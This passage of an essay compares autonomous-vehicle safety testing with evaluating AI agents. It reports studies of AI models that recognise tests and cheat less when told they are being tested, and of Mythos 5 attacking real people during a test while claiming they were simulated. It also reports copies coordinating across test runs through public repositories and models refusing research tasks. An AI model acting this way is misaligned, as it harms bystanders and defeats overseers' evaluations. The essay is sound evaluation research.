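Waymo knew about the scenario, since it had designed features for school buses. The public record doesn't show whether its engineers repeated their school-bus tests on the August release. If they did, the staged bus may have pulled in its stop arm too soon for the fault to appear. The case is a good reason to repeat old tests after every update, even one that seems unrelated to them.

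Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district complained that five incidents had happened after the company assured it that software updates would solve the problem. On 12 January 2026, after the recall, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure because the remote worker made the mistake.

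**Freeway construction.** Waymo had known for months before the closure in November 2026 that its cars could drive into freeway construction zones. In April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo took its cars off freeways, began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways nine days later.

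On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from state freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter.

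Waymo knew about this fault but had not fully fixed it. The public record doesn't show whether the November closure had an unusual layout or whether the new software failed in a situation it was supposed to handle. It also doesn't show how Waymo tested the update. One arrangement of cones on a track would be a weak test. Because the cars had prioritized avoiding other hazards, testers would also need to combine the cones with another hazard, such as a vehicle approaching fast from behind.

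The 16 incidents happened on only four dates, probably because cars with the same software met the same closures. They are evidence about only a few situations, so a crash or violation rate that treated them as independent would look more precise than it is.

Waymo's injury-crash figures could not have revealed this problem in advance, because they compare its cars with human drivers only on surface streets. Waymo has not yet driven enough on freeways to make the comparison there.

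**Emergency responders.** In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, an online copy of a report from The Verge. Such incidents rarely appear in federal crash data because they usually don't involve a collision. For the same reason, they wouldn't count as failures in a test that scores only collisions. It is therefore plausible that Waymo's tests missed this problem because they didn't score the delay. But Waymo may have tested such encounters and measured the delay, and the public record doesn't show whether it did.

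Regulators have started to treat obstruction as a safety failure. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told companies in July 2026 to stop their cars from interfering with first responders. The agency also plans to define "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and create tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas now requires operators to have emergency-response plans. A track crew could test for obstruction by driving an ambulance towards the car in a narrow street and timing how long the car takes to move out of the way.

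### Comparing predictions with later events

Waymo's low crash rate shows that its cars have done well, but not that its tests predicted this. To validate the tests, a company would have to write down its predictions before releasing a version of its software, then compare them with what happened. It should do this separately for each type of conflict, because errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose a company predicted these injury crashes for its next 20 million miles:

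| Type of conflict | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 9 | 8 |
| Crossing traffic at a junction | 2 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 18 |

The predicted total is almost exactly right. But if the junction prediction were correct, the chance of nine or more junction crashes would be only about 1 in 4,000. The tests made junctions look much safer than they were, and pedestrians look more dangerous. The company could also predict more common events, such as hard braking or driving past a stop arm, which would show sooner whether the test results predict safety on the road.

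Waymo has published material for a rough comparison of this kind. In its first simulations of the fatal crashes in Chandler, its ADS avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. (The later comparison with NIEON gave 75%.) On real roads, its injury crashes compare with the human benchmark as follows:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
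|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

The pattern of crashes roughly matches the simulations. Single-vehicle crashes, which a driver usually causes, have almost disappeared. Many more rear-end crashes remain, perhaps because the other driver often causes them and a car in a queue cannot move out of the way.

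This is still weak evidence that the simulations can predict crash rates. The simulations covered fatal crashes in one suburb, while the road figures cover injury crashes in five metropolitan areas. The simulations also started from crashes that human drivers had already had, so they could not reveal new kinds of crash that an ADS might cause. Waymo did not use them to predict how many crashes of each type its cars would have. The figure of 82% appears in both the simulations and the road record by coincidence, because the two measure different things.

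Researchers also have much less to compare than they did with crash-test ratings. Manufacturers sold cars with poor ratings, and researchers could count the deaths in them. A company that finds a serious fault in its ADS will normally fix it before release, so nobody learns how often the faulty version would have crashed. Comparing companies would help, because some would have better test results than others. But only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate its competitors' crash rates. IIHS argues that the federal reporting system needs to improve before fleets grow much larger. If regulators required every operator to report its miles, and kept a dated copy of each company's test predictions, researchers could start to compare those predictions with actual crash rates.

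## Applying these methods to AI systems

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions as well as write text. Suppose a company offers an agent that buys office goods. A customer asks it for 40 chairs by Friday, for no more than £4,000. The agent contacts sellers, some of whom use AI agents of their own, then negotiates and pays from the customer's account. Like a car in traffic, it has to deal with others who have their own aims, make mistakes and sometimes behave badly. Most parts of a driving test have an equivalent:

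| Driving test | Test of the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Vehicle under test | The agent, including its model, instructions, tools and spending limit |
| ODD | Office goods from registered British sellers, up to £5,000 an order |
| Scripted scenario | A seller adds a delivery fee at the last step |
| Background vehicles | Simulated customers, sellers and other agents |
| Adversary | A seller who tries to make the agent overpay or reveal private details |
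| Reference driver | A competent human buyer with the same messages and authority |
| Collision | An unauthorised payment, a leak of private data, a wrong order |
| Naturalistic distribution | How often customers and sellers do each of these things in real orders |

Suppose a seller quotes £95 a chair, or £3,800 in total, then adds a delivery fee. Any fee above £200 puts the order over the customer's limit, so the agent should ask the customer or try another seller. Testers can vary the fee from £0 to £500, along with the seller's wording, the time left and the number of other sellers. An agent that stops when the fee is £400 may still pay a fee of £210, so testers need to try several fees, just as they try several gaps when testing a cut-in.

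Many AI tests give a model a fixed question and score its answer, which makes them closer to open-loop driving tests. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how people interact with it. An open-loop test of the purchasing agent would show it a recorded chat and score its next message. In a closed-loop test, the seller can reply to that message. If the agent objects to the fee, the seller might drop it or threaten to sell the chairs to someone else, and the agent might give in at the seller's third attempt.

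Testers could set the human standard by showing the same messages to ten experienced buyers. If all ten notice the fee, an agent that misses it has a fault. If they all accept a well-forged safety certificate, a competent buyer probably couldn't have prevented that loss. But a machine should sometimes do better than a person, as with emergency braking. Comparing a total with a limit is simple arithmetic, so testers have no reason to allow the agent a human buyer's error rate.

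### Automated auditors

Petri, an open-source tool that the AI developer Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to test another. An auditor model plays the users and tools, the target is the model under test, and a judge model scores the conversation. An audit of the purchasing agent might go like this:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the agent hides its mistakes from the customer".
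2. The auditor writes the target's instructions and invents its tools, such as a payment system.
3. The auditor sends a message as the customer. When the target tries to pay a seller, the auditor makes up the payment system's reply.
4. The auditor reads the target's response and chooses its next move. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. The judge reads the conversation and scores it for deception and other bad behaviour.

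The auditor does the work of both the simulated drivers and the search program. It doesn't follow the naturalistic distribution, so the share of audits with bad behaviour doesn't estimate the failure rate on real orders.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess each Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). It lets testers change the auditor and the target separately and links Petri to Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. This addresses part of the problem noted earlier with Waymo's reference driver, where one company built the car, the standard and the simulation.

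A new add-on, Dish, runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use. According to Meridian Labs, the target gets its real instructions and tools, and the auditor acts only as the user. This resembles the track tests that put a real car among simulated traffic. Testers of the purchasing agent would still have to replace the payment system with a dummy.

The judge's mistakes can greatly distort the reported rate when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose the agent deceives a customer in one conversation out of 1,000, and the judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 real deceptions and 999 honest conversations. The reported rate would be about 11 times the true one, so people need to read the flagged conversations before reporting a rate. If the judge refuses to score a conversation, Petri keeps it without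 a score, according to the tool's release notes from Meridian Labs. These conversations may be among the worst, so testers should read them too.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built more realistic test software on top of Petri. *Investigating models for misalignment* describes how AISI used this software to test whether three Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. None did, though two often refused certain tasks. AISI warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. To check the method, testers could train a model to sabotage research and see whether the auditor exposes it, just as they could plant faults to check a search that finds few crashes.

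### Forecasting rare behaviour

A thousand tests may not reveal a failure that occurs once in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks using each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model shows the bad behaviour in response. A query with a p of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if testers try it once. But the researchers can often calculate p without waiting for a failure, because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might produce.

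They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The statistics of extreme values suggest that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit the line to the highest scores in their sample and extend it. The highest score among n queries should be near the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, so

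highest ψ ≈ −(ln n + b) / a

Suppose that the riskiest of 100 test orders has a p of about one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of about one in 10,000. These values fix the line, which gives the following forecast:

| Number of orders | Highest p |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

After a thousand apparently safe orders, the company would therefore expect at least one order in a million to have a substantial chance of causing a failure.

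Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. For misuse of the model, such as requests for dangerous information, 86% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Errors of that size are too large for estimating a crash rate precisely, but a developer can still use the forecasts to anticipate problems that will appear after release.

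Unlike importance sampling, the method doesn't change the mix of queries, so testers don't need to know how probable each query is. They do need a sample that resembles real use. If sellers invent a new trick after the launch, the sample will contain nothing like it, and the line can't account for it.

### Failures that appear only in groups

Some failures appear only when several agents work together or compete. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace*, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, a bias that a test with a single seller could not have revealed. This gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

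In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues staffed simulated consulting and software firms with teams of AI agents. The teams were more effective than single agents but kept less closely to the ethical behaviour their developers intended.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In this test, every sepsis patient the program missed died. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 costs $1,445 a patient. The researchers could therefore measure which goal the agents sacrificed.

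Researchers compared one agent with a team of nine running the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of five models tested, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

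In another task, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder handled one part of the program, and often nobody ran the whole thing or fixed the harm it caused. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't randomly assign teams to test their work, and it was weaker for the recommender.

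Changes to the team are better evidence. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the average sepsis score by 26 points, and adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32. Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. All five models were from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

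In those teams, everyone worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent a different user, as in the purchasing example. They ran 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody, with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The table gives the share of the best possible result for the first two tasks, and the share of successful bookings for the clinic:

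| Task | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent clinic patients | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Larger groups did worse at sharing the budget, partly because many agents did nothing. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

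The group orders are the closest match to the purchasing agent. Agents for up to 16 users filled one food cart or arranged one booking, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent the request, but received it before paying in only 47% to 67% of cases. Agents that received the request in time honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for the others.

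Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the reruns succeeded. But 46% succeeded when the researchers changed nothing, so the 73% figure alone would make the check look much more effective than it was. Putting one agent in charge of payment made almost no difference, although a lead agent had helped a lot with the computing budget.

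A company testing the purchasing agent should therefore have several copies work on one shared order, and include other companies' agents where it can. It should also test the ordering platform, because in this experiment an ordinary software check on payment helped more than giving one agent authority over the others.

### Where the comparison is weakest

A language model has no narrow operational design domain (ODD). The same model may buy chairs, write code, discuss a medical problem and plan a holiday. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers often make generative AI open-ended on purpose, which makes it hard to decide what to measure.

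The best reply is to limit the claim to one deployment. The company claims only that this version of the agent, with these tools and this spending limit, can buy office goods. It can enforce part of this restriction with ordinary software, for example by blocking unregistered sellers, but it also has to test whether the agent declines other jobs. Good results for this agent are weak evidence about how the same model would behave in a hospital. A developer that supplies thousands of companies can test for general tendencies such as lying, but can't give one failure rate that applies to all of them.

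There is also no agreed natural distribution of tasks, but for one deployment the company can use its own records. If it has 50,000 past orders and none includes a forged certificate, it can be 95% confident that the true frequency is below about 6 in 100,000, provided that future orders resemble past ones. They may not, because sellers who learn that they are dealing with an agent may try things they wouldn't try on a person, much as pedestrians may learn to step in front of a cautious car. The company should therefore keep updating the mix of tasks, and show how its estimate changes if forged certificates become ten times as common.

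Physics doesn't limit an adversary that works with words. A seller can send an AI agent any message, and a program can send thousands. If each attempt has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of fooling the agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2% over 20 attempts and 63% over 1,000. A claim that the agent "resists manipulation" therefore means little unless the tester reports how many attempts the adversary had and what it knew.

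Testers can set their own limits, such as one seller account and 20 messages, and check whether a careful human buyer would have spotted the trick. They should also consider that sellers share what works. One successful message may fool every copy of the agent, so many copies can fail at once, as robotaxis in a fleet can when they share a fault.

Finally, failures by AI systems are often less clear-cut than a collision. A payment of £4,050 against a limit of £4,000 is easy to detect. But if an agent falsely tells a seller that it has a cheaper offer, some people would call this lying and others bargaining. Paliskara and colleagues scored the results of orders and bookings directly from computer records. To identify invented claims, they used a language model as a judge, but had not checked its verdicts against human ones.

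A company can divide its results in the same way, reporting unauthorised payments as firm counts. For disputed conduct, it should publish the rule it uses to classify it and say how often human judges agree. This works well for an AI that buys chairs but much less well for one that gives advice, because harm from advice may take months to appear and have several causes.

### When a model recognises a test

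AISI found before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, or that it had good reason for its suspicion. To learn how well the model can tell tests from real tasks, testers also need to know how often it suspects a test during real use. A model that suspected a test in 96% of tests could barely tell the two apart if it also did so in 90% of real tasks, but could do so very well if the rate in real tasks were only 1%.

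Models make mistakes in both directions. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classed real conversations, especially harmful or strange ones, as tests. When given real harmful requests, Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model mentioned a possible test in about 1% of cases. Both models are much older than Mythos 5.2.

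Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no bad behaviour, but the model says in 960 of them that it suspects a test. If suspicion has no effect on its behaviour, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate of bad behaviour in such scenarios is below 0.3%. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the remaining 40 runs are informative, and the upper limit rises to 7%. Even that limit assumes that the 40 runs resemble the other 960, and that the model never suspects a test without mentioning it.

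Recognising a test seems to change some models' behaviour more than others'. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tools and code to use in its tests. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the test for real use in 4.6% of pairs before the change and 32.8% after it, where guessing would give 50%. Sonnet 4.5, the model under test, cheated about equally often before and after the change. Kissane and colleagues call this result preliminary because a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is in a test or in real use.

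Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, cheated less when a task's instructions included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53% (peralice, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one unusual environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, tests that tell the model it is being tested could understate cheating by a factor of about five.

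Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they recognize tests. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. However, cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. That estimate would be more useful than another count of such transcripts.

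A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully because it thinks someone is grading its conduct, or more recklessly because it thinks the people around it are simulated. In a July 2026 security test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

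Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may do so after release. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models did better in such tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test.

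Testers can make it harder for models to recognize a test by using realistic software, but the tasks need to be realistic too. AISI ran descriptions of real tasks through its test software, and models couldn't reliably tell the results from real use. They could still pick out the alignment tests because the tasks looked suspicious. For example, an AI purchasing agent may find nothing odd in an order for chairs but suspect a test if the seller offers it a bribe in the second message.

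The company could instead place a few dummy sellers among the real ones, with ordinary prices and small incentives to misbehave. It could also check the agent's conduct on real orders, much as regulators can measure exhaust gases on ordinary roads. Testers can also run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. A large difference in the results is a warning that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but a small difference is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

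### Keeping the test site safe

The agents in the July 2026 test reached real people because they had internet access. AISI reported that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes separate incidents in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation reached real systems because of a configuration mistake.

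AI testers need an equivalent of the foam car, and AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For the purchasing agent, this means dummy money, dummy sellers and no way to reach real sellers. Instructing the agent not to contact real sellers isn't enough, because the test partly measures whether it follows instructions.

Internet access can also invalidate statistics that assume test runs are independent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs.

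### Safety cases for AI

AI developers have also borrowed the safety case, which British nuclear regulation formally introduced in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argue that the AI version leaves out much of what makes the original useful. They explain that engineers normally start a safety case at the beginning of a design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly used it to argue, once a model exists, that tests found no reason to withhold it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of evidence.

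They also object to how AI researchers build the arguments in safety cases. In one published example, a claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on test results, with no argument for why those results were enough. If developers use the term "safety case" without the methods behind it, they can't cite the record of safety cases in other industries as a reason to trust their own.

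The criticism is fair, but the remedy has limits. Unlike an aircraft engineer, who can calculate how a thicker spar changes the load a wing will bear, AI developers can't yet calculate how a change in training data will affect a system's behaviour. Weidinger and colleagues note how hard it is to trace that behaviour back to design choices. The argument for an AI system will therefore have to rely more on tests than the argument for an aircraft does, which makes test recognition a more serious problem.

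Some developers now look beyond tests of the finished model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument into numbered claims. One concerns whether the training processes were likely to produce hidden and widespread bad behaviour. Others concern experience with earlier models and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outsiders can at least see which claims would be weaker if that were true.

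The company would begin a fuller safety case for the purchasing agent before choosing a model. It would explain why the agent needs to make payments at all and why its limit is £5,000. It would then describe the tests, a trial with perhaps 100 customers, the monitoring of complaints, and the conditions for switching the agent off. If customers later reported a kind of loss that the tests had never produced, the company would have to change the tests and the safety argument.

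### How far crash-testing is a model

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from transport and other industries. Tests should track real-world harm, testers should keep revising what they measure, and the institutions that do this work need funding. Early car safety efforts focused on drivers' mistakes. Later efforts addressed crashworthiness, which in Europe grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. In the United States, a 1966 law led to the agency that became NHTSA. In 2015, NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety measures had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

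Weidinger and colleagues illustrate revising a test with AI-written code that works but that users misunderstand and misapply. A test of whether the code runs would miss this problem, so testers should also test whether people can read it. IIHS similarly added a passenger-side test after finding that cars with strong driver's sides had weaker passenger sides.

Testing an AI agent differs from crash testing because the agent may recognise that it is being tested, and its adversaries can change tactics, while a barrier can't. Test results for AI are also harder to check against real harm than crash ratings, because models change every few months and nobody records their failures as consistently as police record serious crashes. Testing an agent's conduct is therefore much more like testing crash avoidance, which is harder to test even for cars.

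Crashworthiness does have an equivalent, which is how much damage follows an agent's failure. Testers can replace the agent with a simple program that spends as much as it can, and measure how much is lost before the payment system stops it. Suppose the limits are £5,000 an order and £10,000 a day, and the company takes a day to notice. One customer can lose £10,000, and if 2,000 customers' agents fail together, the total is £20 million. A 24-hour delay on payments to new sellers might reduce the loss to almost nothing. An outside body could run this test on every company's product and publish the findings. The agent's ability to recognise tests would not affect the results, because the test replaces the agent.
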